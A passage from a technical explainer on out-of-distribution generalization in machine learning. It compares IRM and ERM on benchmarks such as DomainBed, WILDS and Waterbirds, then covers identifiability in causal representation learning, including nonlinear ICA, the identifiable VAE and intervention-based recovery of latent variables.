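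Under the third rule, IRM reaches 65.2% in the hard test and ERM reaches 30.0%. IRM's score is close to what Arjovsky and colleagues originally reported. The penalty can therefore produce a network that mostly ignores colour, but identifying that network among the 20 candidates required labelled images from the test environment. Someone with such images could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

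They also point out that Colored MNIST is unusual among the seven datasets. In the others, the environment changes which images occur but probably not the correct label for a given image. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the two methods in theory and finds that in this situation, with enough data, both approach the same predictor. They approach different predictors when the image also contains effects of the target or features that share a hidden cause with it. Six of DomainBed's datasets may therefore test IRM where it has little advantage.

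### Cameras, hospitals and satellites

Classifiers trained on photographs rarely have to recognise cartoons in practice, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves suggested more realistic tests. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the conditions change as they would in actual use. The table shows four of the six image datasets, with ERM's score under familiar conditions and the scores of ERM and IRM under new ones.

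| Task | What is new | ERM, familiar | ERM, new | IRM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | Camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, which uses macro F1, a score that weights rare and common species equally. For the cells and the satellite pictures, Koh and colleagues measured the "familiar" score on the new data after including some of it in training, so the gap in those two rows cannot come from the new images being harder.

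IRM did worse than ERM in all four tasks. The difference was smaller than the variation between training runs for the tissue slides, but large for the animals and cells. IRM did clearly better than ERM on only one WILDS dataset, a collection of online comments, and Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to showing the network more examples from the rarer groups.

These results are stronger evidence against IRM as a training method than against stable features. The 8.2% score on the cells suggests that the penalty kept the network from learning much, so the test is weak evidence of how well a truly invariant predictor would do. Koh and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets on which ERM loses accuracy, and left out several realistic ones on which it does not.

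WILDS chose hyperparameters using environments that were in neither the training set nor the test set. On most of its data, this worked at least as well as DomainBed's first rule. WILDS has many more environments than DomainBed, including 323 camera traps, so performance on one set of unfamiliar cameras is a reasonable guide to performance on another.

### Larger networks and averaged networks

ResNet-50 is small by current standards, and newer networks do much better on the same pictures. ERM scored 47.2% on Terra Incognita in DomainBed, while HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists scores of up to 69.6%. The top entry combines a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, with a method that matches features between environments, so we can't tell from its score how much the matching contributed.

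Pretraining makes such scores harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that information about the test environment can leak into a model through its pretrained weights. For example, cartoons are not a new kind of image for a network that has already learned from labelled cartoons. The 2024 version of the paper recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test environments instead of one.

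Olawale Salaudeen, a researcher at MIT, argues in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that even with large amounts of data, models in some critical situations still need protection against spurious correlations. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites WILDS as evidence that methods that excel on artificial tasks leave substantial performance gaps when conditions change naturally.

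Ensembles have given the most reliable improvement, although they are not designed to identify causes. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, or averages one network's weights over the course of training. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods based on invariance, matching or augmentation have not consistently beaten ERM in fair comparisons, whereas ensembles beat it by a large margin. In one example from the Terra Incognita leaderboard, the same method and network score 60.7% without weight averaging and 65% with it.

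Vuong and colleagues explain this by a condition that any successful method must meet, which is that its representation keeps all the information in the image about the stable features. Suppose horns and body shape both identify the cows in the training pictures. A single network might learn only the horns and fail when they are hidden, but an ensemble of several networks is more likely to use both. Matching features between environments can discard a stable feature that looks different in each environment. An ensemble would also keep information about the grass, so its better predictions don't show that it has found the causes.

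Some researchers do report gains from methods based on causal models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, train one branch of a network to recognise the object and another to recognise the environment, and penalise dependence between the two. They report that their method compares well with the best existing methods on current benchmarks. The method also randomly changes the style of the training images, which could improve accuracy even if the first branch has not isolated a cause. They acknowledge that several "causal features" can fit the same data even when the two branches are independent.

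### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background, so the two mismatched groups contain 184 and 56 images, compared with 3,498 and 1,057 for the matched groups. Researchers usually report accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network classifies least accurately.

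Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the data with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
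| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on those images. The network trained only on grey backgrounds (last row) cannot have learned any link between water and waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images is about the same as that of the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on a spurious correlation, because unfamiliar backgrounds can also cause errors.

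Their method, deep feature reweighting, makes use of what the network already encodes:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction.
3. Take a set of held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups, and train a new last layer on it while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps prediction when it usually matches the type of bird. Group DRO, which trains the entire network to reduce error in the worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and required background labels for every training image.

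Pretraining may explain part of this, since the network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When the digit always agreed, a new last layer could still recover the harder feature if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

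Retraining only the last layer also reduced a network's reliance on texture over shape less than training the whole network did. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining the last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on such images reached 81.4%.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) also finds that the final classifier is often at fault. It reports large gains from holding the representation fixed and correcting only the classifier, and concludes that features with the same distribution in every environment are neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. But training does not always produce features that a classifier can use well. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), Zhou,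 Bi and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on Waterbirds with an objective that spreads the classes apart. The network correctly classified only 10.9% of waterbirds on land.

The person who balances the images supplies the information about which feature to ignore. If the pasted waterbirds also had slightly sharper edges than the landbirds, balancing the backgrounds would not remove that clue, and the new last layer could use it. Replacing a background with grey is an intervention, but it only shows what causes the classifier's prediction, which may differ from what causes the target.

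### A test with known causes, in tables

It is hard to compare causal features with all features in photographs because nobody has a list of either. Nastl and Hardt made the comparison with tables instead in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Their 16 tasks include predicting income, diabetes and deaths in hospital. For each task, they used published research to select the columns that almost certainly influence the target, and a larger set of "arguably causal" columns. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, they classed 4 of the 25 columns as causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 as arguably causal.

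In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were more accurate than models that used only causal columns, in both familiar and new environments. They also lost no more accuracy when moving from familiar environments to new ones. Adding known effects of the target to the causal columns improved predictions in new environments. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and similar methods, which typically did no better on those tasks than standard models that used the causal or arguably causal columns.

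The result is strong evidence against using only known causes when the aim is accuracy under ordinary changes. It is weaker evidence about complete sets of causes, because the strict selections were sometimes tiny. In two intensive care tasks, five of the 7,491 columns counted as causal.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that many of the supposedly causal columns were less stable than the others. In the income task, for example, the relation of income to race and to place of birth changed greatly between environments. Either those columns were not causes or hidden confounders distorted their relation to the target. Many of the non-causal columns barely changed, so keeping them was bound to help.

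They support this with a simulation in which y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. Suppose there is one extra feature, a and b equal 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A regression on both features then has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in the test, and a regression on x alone has 1 + s². At s = 1 the errors are 1 and 2, and at s = −1 they are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping r reduces the test error only if its relation to y loses more than half its strength. However, read as a structural equation, the formula makes r a cause of y as well, so the simulation shows that using an unstable feature can increase test error but doesn't test whether using a non-causal one does.

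Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) also blame hidden confounders in *When Shift Happens*. They prove that if a confounder's distribution changes between environments, good prediction requires learning something specific to each environment. Extra feature columns help because they can stand in for the confounder. In one comparison, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate in new environments with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. IRM's accuracy rose in the same order, from 61.2% to 64.9%.

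A similar effect could occur in images. Kirichenko and colleagues mention pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens found in X-rays from particular hospitals. A token identifies the hospital, and so indicates how common pneumonia is among its patients, but it does not cause the disease. It improves predictions at hospitals the model was trained on and is useless or misleading elsewhere.

### Can these benchmarks detect a harmful feature?

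On many benchmarks, the models that do best in familiar environments also do best in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This is puzzling if spurious features do so much harm. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks change the environment in the wrong way. As in Li's two-bit model, a shortcut that becomes only slightly less reliable can still predict better than the stable feature, so models that use it score higher.

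Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. By this argument, ERM's success on most of DomainBed is not evidence that it ignores spurious features. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

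Part of the disagreement is over the word "spurious". According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), machine learning researchers often call a correlation spurious because it fails to hold in new data. By that definition, a benchmark in which every useful correlation persists has no spurious features, though it may still have many features that do not cause the target. Even a well-specified benchmark tests whether correlations are unstable rather than whether they are causal.

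Accuracy on the line is also an unreliable sign of whether a benchmark is suitable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. With little noise, accuracy on familiar and new data rose together, but with more noise, one rose as the other fell. Satellite images with noisy labels showed the same reversal, which disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the noise. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that accuracy on the line can hold for a widely used test set as a whole but fail on coherent subsets of it.

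Averaging also conflicts with the theoretical guarantee, which is about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt explain that a model using all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large and the target's own mechanism stays the same. In their simulations, causal features predict better only after a strong change. A fair test would therefore report the worst environment. ERM's average of 52.0% on Colored MNIST hides an accuracy of 10.0% in one environment, compared with 72.7% and 73.2% in the other two.

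Worst-case performance depends on which environments are included in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in the new environment, as it does in two of the original three, the methods tested still did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. When colour mostly disagreed with the label, the gap nearly closed, because models tested on the hardest environment had been trained on another with the same reversed relation.

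## What can one observational dataset reveal about hidden variables?

The methods covered so far look for features that predict or change a target. Causal representation learning tries instead to recover the latent variables behind the image. In the simplest version, n latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) determine the pixels x through a mixing function f:

x = f(z)

The latent variables may also cause one another, as when the climate influences the ground. The researcher sees only the images and knows neither f nor the equations that link the latent variables.

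Nearly every result in this area assumes that different latent values never produce the same image. This assumption fails in some ordinary cases. For example, a large cow far away can look exactly like a small cow nearby, and then no method can recover both size and distance from the image.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) uses a simulated coin to show why more data cannot make up for missing assumptions. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4. Someone who watched a million tosses could estimate the ratio precisely but could not determine μ.

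### Grades of recovery

Researchers mean several different things when they say a method recovers the latent variables. Suppose the true variables are climate wetness c, animal size a and ground greenness g, and that c influences both a and g.

| Recovery up to | What the method learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and rescaling | Each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable | 2g, c³ and −a |
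| Blocks | Each learned group is an invertible function of one true group | c by itself, and the pair a + g, a − g |
| Mixing with ancestors | Each learned variable combines one true variable with its direct and indirect causes | c, a + c and g + 0.5c |
| A linear mixture | Each learned variable is a weighted sum of all the true ones | a + g + c, a − g and g − 2c |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the finest grade as

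ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j))

where ẑⱼ is a learned variable, π changes the order and ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single number. For blocks, the same formula applies to groups of variables. Li and colleagues regard recovery up to blocks as weaker but often more realistic.

The grade determines what a researcher can do with the learned variables. At the finest grade, changing one learned variable changes one property of the scene. With mixing, changing one variable can change several properties. Suppose the learned variables are ĉ = c and ĝ = g + 0.5c. Raising ĝ while holding ĉ fixed only makes the ground greener. But raising ĉ by 1 while holding ĝ fixed makes the climate wetter and lowers the greenness of the ground by 0.5.

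### Rotating two Gaussian variables

The size-and-brightness example of Moran and Aragam, in which two mixtures of the latent variables fit the images as well as the originals, is one case of a general argument. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and standard normal. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now rotate the pair through any angle θ:

u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

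A rotation preserves distances from the origin, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². It also preserves areas. Therefore u has the same density as z, and u₁ and u₂ are again independent and standard normal. As in that example, a mixing function that first rotates u back to z produces the same distribution of images. Since θ can be any angle, there are infinitely many such models, and for most angles each new variable mixes both of the old ones.

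Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion when the mixing is linear. The distribution of Gaussian data depends only on its means, variances and covariances. Ten observed variables have 55 variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes ten latent variables into them has 100 entries.

The problem arises in practice because many image-generating networks, including the usual variational autoencoder, assume that their latent variables are independent and standard normal. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a probability distribution over a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from numbers sampled from that distribution. Even if it reproduces the distribution of the images perfectly, its latent variables can be a rotation of the true ones.

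### Why other distributions do not solve the problem

If the mixing is linear, the latent variables can be recovered up to order and scale, provided they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are uniform, their possible values fill a square, and rotating the square visibly changes the direction of its edges. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this non-Gaussian structure to recover the variables. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the weighted sums of the observed variables that are least Gaussian.

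Pixels are nonlinear functions of most latent variables. For example, if pixels depended linearly on a white dot's horizontal position, placing the dot halfway between two positions would produce the average of the two images. That average shows two grey dots instead of one white dot in the middle.

Without linearity, independence is a very weak requirement. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. Georges Darmois devised the underlying construction in 1952. It works for any two dependent variables, such as a child's age and height. Suppose we replace height with the child's height percentile among children of the same age. At every age, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of age, and the two together determine height.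 But we could just as well start from any other combination, such as age plus height, and compute height percentiles among children with the same sum. Each starting point gives a different pair of independent variables that explains the data completely.

Knowing the exact distribution of the latent variables does not help recover them either. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One can convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after the first step, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, which takes the sum and difference divided by √2, and (0.82, 0.82) after the last step. The new variables are again independent and uniform, although each depends on both of the originals. A flexible neural network can undo this conversion within its mixing function, so either pair can generate the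 same images.

### How the causal arrow disappears

The argument so far has concerned independent latent variables. Causal representation learning also aims to find the arrows between them, and these can disappear in the same way. Let z₁ be the wetness of the climate and z₂ the greenness of the ground, with

z₁ := e₁

z₂ := 0.8z₁ + 0.6e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise. Both latent variables then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The reversed model z₂ := e₂′ and z₁ := 0.8z₂ + 0.6e₁′ has the same joint distribution. Even somebody who had measured wetness and greenness directly could not determine from these data which causes which. The models disagree about interventions, however. Setting z₁ to 2 raises the average of z₂ to 1.6 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

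When the variables are hidden, a third model fits as well, and it has no arrow at all. Substituting the equations into the mixing function gives

x = f(e₁, 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂) = g(e₁, e₂)

The latent variables are now e₁, the wetness, and e₂, which measures how much greener the ground is than expected from the wetness. They are independent, and the mixing function now includes the influence of climate on ground. The same substitution works for any structural causal model in which the noise variables determine the latent variables and vice versa. If the mixing function can be anything, no collection of images can show that the latent variables cause one another.

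### Twelve thousand models without labels

For several years, researchers nevertheless pursued disentanglement, the separation of latent variables, by training variational autoencoders with extra penalties that favour independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in theory and in practice in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

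Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution of these variables unchanged while making every new variable depend on every original one almost everywhere. So even if a method finds the true variables, another model fits the same images equally well with variables that each mix all the true ones. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent latent variables. The theorem leaves open whether particular methods tend to find the true variables on real data, because it does not account for the structure of networks and image collections.

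To find out, they compared six methods on seven datasets of simple images, such as drawings of shapes and pictures of toy-like objects. The true latent variables were known, so they could score how well each model had separated those variables. They trained more than 12,000 models in total, running every method on each dataset at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's random starting point.

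On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. This would be expected if many different solutions fit the images equally well and training reached one of them by chance.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the other measures that require no labels consistently predicted the separation scores. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials when they kept the same score, and in 54.9% when they changed the score as well.

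The penalties made the sampled latent values less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally represent each image by its average latent values, and for most methods these averages became more correlated as the penalty grew. Better-separated representations also did not reliably allow a second model to learn from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later and larger version of the study, reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models on eight datasets. It also found that disentanglement scores do not always agree with one another.

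The experiment used one network design and a fixed range of penalties, so an untested combination might still work. But together with the theorem, it shifted attention to which additional assumptions or data would identify the true variables.

### An observed variable that changes the latent ones

One approach is to record another variable with each image, such as the time or the country, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) takes this approach, and Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) built on it in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* to develop the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE).

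A linear example shows why the extra variable helps. In country A, z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. In country B they are still independent, but z₁ has variance 4. The rotated variables u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent in country A. In country B, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The assumption that the latent variables are independent within each country therefore rules out the rotated pair.

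The change must affect the variables differently. If both variances rose to 4 in country B, the rotated variables would remain independent there. They would also remain independent if only the means changed, because moving the centre of a round cloud of points does not reveal its original axes. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when only the means change, adding more countries never removes the ambiguity.

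For general mixing functions, iVAE assumes that the latent variables are independent given the observed variable u, and that each has a density of the form

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

with j running from 1 to k. The functions Tᵢⱼ are the same for every u, and only the weights λᵢⱼ change. For a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are z and z².

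The key step in the theory is to compare the same image under two values of u. Without noise in the pixels,

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] + constant

where the constant does not depend on the image. The mixing function stretches and squeezes the space of images in the same way for every u, so its contribution cancels. Two models that agree on the distribution of images for every u must agree on the right-hand side too. Each value of u other than u₀ supplies one linear equation, and there are nk unknown quantities Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ). With nk + 1 suitably different values of u, one can solve the equations, and the two models' quantities can differ only by a linear transformation and a shift.

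This is recovery up to a linear mixture of the Tᵢⱼ. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, Khemakhem and colleagues prove the finest grade of recovery, in which each learned variable depends on one true variable. If k is 1, they prove the same result when the functions Tᵢ₁ are not monotonic, for example when only the variances of Gaussian variables change. Recovering five Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change requires 11 values of u, and recovering a hundred requires 201.

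In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 values of u, iVAE's learned variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with their best-matching true variables. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two versions with penalties that encourage independence failed to recover the true variables. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the theorem extends to discrete observations, because the proof contained an error. Digital pixel values are also discrete, although researchers usually treat them as continuous.

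The guarantee also depends on ideal training. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the theory requires an infinitely flexible model, unlimited data, an encoder that can represent the correct distribution of latent values for each image, and training that reaches the global optimum. In practice, the effect of a causal constraint can also depend strongly on the training task, as Li and colleagues found when they combined causal constraints with different tasks, such as rebuilding an image or filling in its hidden parts.

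A more basic limitation is that iVAE requires the latent variables to be independent given u, so it allows no arrows between them. If wetter places within each country have both more cows and more grass, animal and ground are dependent given the country, and the theorem does not apply. Using the climate of each photograph as u would solve this case, but it requires the researcher to have measured the confounder.

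One can still find causal arrows between measured variables by treating the noise as the latent variables. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ is independent of the noise in x₂, whereas x₂ depends on the noise in both. Khemakhem and colleagues applied this to brain scans that recorded activity in several regions. The resulting graph contained two anatomically impossible arrows, both of which corresponded to indirect effects. The researchers already knew which regions to compare, but when the data are photographs, the variables to compare are not known in advance.

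Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that the difference of log densities in the iVAE argument also underlies several results on interventions. They use it to show that two models that agree under the observed conditions also agree under a new one exactly when the relation between their log-density differences still holds there. For example, if the effects of season and time of day on these differences add up, pictures from summer days, summer nights and winter days determine what winter nights look like, but they may not if the two effects interact.

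### Restricting the mixing function or the latent distribution

Other methods restrict the model instead of requiring an extra variable. An early paper, *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Zhang and Chan, 2008), suggests choosing the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear. This selects one of infinitely many solutions, but it is the right one only if the true mixing function is also nearly linear.

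Wang's *Harnessing Geometric Signatures in Causal Representation Learning* describes a result that allows the latent variables to be correlated. The result assumes a polynomial mixing function and variables with "independent support", meaning that every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of another. The cow example meets this condition if some cows stand on sand and some camels on grass.

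The polynomial assumption reduces the ambiguity to a linear mixture, and independent support then removes the mixing. Wang gives an example in which z₁ lies between 1 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 2. Suppose someone proposes the sum and the difference as the latent variables. If the sum is 4, both variables must be 2, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The range of one proposed variable depends on the value of the other, which rules the pair out. Together, the two assumptions allow the latent variables to be recovered up to order, shift and scale.

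This argument depends on the edges of the distribution, and therefore on rare images. A collection with no cows on sand would make the true variables look wrong. Causal links between latent variables can also make some combinations impossible, and Wang uses interventions for such cases. The polynomial assumption is doubtful for photographs in which one object hides another, because pixels change abruptly at the edge of the nearer object.

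Moran and Aragam discuss an alternative for linear models that relies on anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on only one latent variable. If each latent variable has at least two anchors, a rotation of the latent variables would destroy this pattern, and under some further assumptions one can find the anchors from the covariances. Anchors are plausible among genes, but pixels are poor candidates because lighting affects almost all of them and any object may move in front of them.

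One can also assume that the latent variables form clusters, such as day and night, and are independent and Gaussian within each cluster. The cluster then replaces iVAE's extra variable, but the algorithm has to infer the cluster from the images. As in the two-country example, independence identifies the axes only if the clusters differ in more than their centres.

Knowing which images belong together can also help. If a researcher knows that several photographs show the same cow, the properties that stay constant across them form one block and those that vary form another. This usually allows the researcher to recover each block, but not the individual variables within it. Pairs of images taken before and after a change can reveal more.

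### What purely observational data can reveal

All of these approaches either add information or restrict how the latent variables can depend on one another or produce the pixels. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) use a single unlabeled dataset and allow any acyclic causal graph. But they assume that the observed data are a linear mixture of the latent variables, and that every latent variable is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise.

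Nonlinearity makes causes and effects look different. Take z₁ := ε₁ and z₂ := z₁² + ε₂, with noise of variance 1. Then

log p(z₁, z₂) = −z₁²/2 − (z₂ − z₁²)²/2 + constant

The second derivative with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere. With respect to z₁ it is −1 + 2z₂ − 6z₁², which varies because z₁ influences z₂. In general, the second derivative is constant only for variables that have no effects. Since the mixing is linear, the method can search the observed data for directions in which the second derivative is constant. It separates out the variables with no effects, removes them and repeats the search on the rest.

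Even in this small model, the data do not fully determine z₂. The sum z₂ + 3z₁ equals z₁² + 3z₁ + ε₂, which is also a nonlinear function of z₁ plus Gaussian noise, so it satisfies the same assumptions as z₂. The method recovers z₁ up to scale and z₂ up to an added multiple of z₁. Predicting the learned z₂ from z₁ and keeping the errors then recovers the noise ε₂.

With more variables, each recovered variable can be mixed with variables other than its ancestors. Welch and colleagues arrange the variables in layers according to the longest causal path from each one to a variable with no effects. They prove that each variable is identifiable up to a linear mixture of the variables in its own layer and all higher layers, and that the noise is identifiable up to mixing within a layer. In general, no method can do better under these assumptions, because the Gaussian noise variables within a layer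 can be rotated into one another.

In the example with climate, animal and ground, the climate is recoverable, but the animal's size and the ground's greenness lie in the same layer. The method can return two different mixtures of them, with no way to determine which part belongs to the cow. The theorem covers this causal graph, but it implies that the method cannot separate the animal from its background.

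Estimation is a further obstacle. Welch and colleagues simulated four latent variables in a chain. When they computed second derivatives from the true equations, the recovered noise correlated with the true noise at 0.999 or higher. When they estimated the derivatives from the data, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.45, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 50,000 did not steadily improve it.

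### Causal direction in photographs

Lopez-Paz and colleagues used a similar asymmetry for a more modest purpose in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*. They took the features of a trained image network as given, rather than trying to recover latent variables, and asked whether each feature looked like a cause or an effect of an object's presence.

The researchers first trained a neural network to recognise the direction of causation from the shape of a scatterplot, using artificial examples in which one variable caused the other. It identified the correct direction for 79% of pairs in a standard collection of real measurements, such as altitude and temperature. They then applied it to photographs of 20 kinds of object, plotting each image feature against a classifier's score for the presence of each object. They also blacked out either the object or its surroundings to measure which of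 the two each feature responded to.

For all 20 kinds of object, the 1% of features that looked most like effects responded more strongly to the object itself than did the 1% that looked most like causes. This fits the idea that a car's wheels are effects of the car's presence. The researchers found no consistent link between apparent causes and the object's surroundings.

The pattern across all 20 classes is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about causes in the scene. The classifier computed its score from the same image features, so the scatterplots partly reflect how the classifier combines them. A hidden confounder, such as the type of street, could also produce an asymmetric scatterplot without either variable causing the other.

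## How do interventions make hidden variables recoverable?

A single collection of images usually leaves some latent variables mixed together, even under strong assumptions. Researchers can separate them using collections gathered under different interventions. Suppose a researcher has three sets of landscape photographs: one from ordinary conditions, one from years with unusual rainfall, and one from a region where farmers decide where grass grows. The data are unpaired because no place appears in more than one set. The researcher did not cause the changes and may not know which latent variable each one affected.

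Under modularity, each intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, and the mixing function is the same in every dataset. Subtracting one dataset's log density from another's therefore cancels the terms they share, as in the argument for the identifiable variational autoencoder. Unlike that argument, the one based on interventions allows the latent variables to cause one another.

### Two latent variables and two pixels

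Let z₁ be the wetness of the climate and z₂ the greenness of the ground, with z₁ causing z₂. An image has only two pixels:

x₁ = z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₂

It follows that z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂, but the researcher sees only the pixels and does not know these formulas. This mixing preserves areas, so the density of an image equals the density of its latent variables:

log p(x) = log p₁(x₁ − x₂) + log p₂(x₂ | x₁ − x₂)

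Here p₁ is the mechanism of z₁ and p₂ is the mechanism of z₂.

In the years with unusual rainfall, another distribution p̃₁ replaces p₁. The term with p₂ stays the same and drops out of the difference:

log p̃(x) − log p(x) = log p̃₁(x₁ − x₂) − log p₁(x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is a function r of x₁ − x₂ alone, so its gradient is r′(x₁ − x₂) times (1, −1). For every image, the gradient of the log density, called the score, therefore differs between the two sets only along the direction (1, −1). A researcher who estimates the score in both sets can find this direction and conclude that x₁ − x₂ is a latent variable, up to scale.

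For example, let z₁ be normally distributed with variance 1 in ordinary years and 4 in the unusual ones. The shift is then 0.75z₁ times (1, −1), which gives (1.5, −1.5) for the image (3, 1), where z₁ = 2, and (−0.75, 0.75) for the image (1, 2), where z₁ = −1.

An intervention on z₂ is harder to interpret. Suppose that z₂ := z₁ + e₂ in ordinary conditions, where e₂ is standard normal noise, and that the farmers' choices make z₂ standard normal regardless of the climate. This perfect intervention changes the log density by z₁²/2 − z₁z₂. Its gradient in the latent coordinates is (z₁ − z₂, −z₁), so both coordinates shift, because the old mechanism of z₂ involved z₁ and the new one does not. In pixel coordinates, the shift is along (1, −2) for the image (1, 0) and along (−1, 1) for the image (1, 1), so its direction differs between images.

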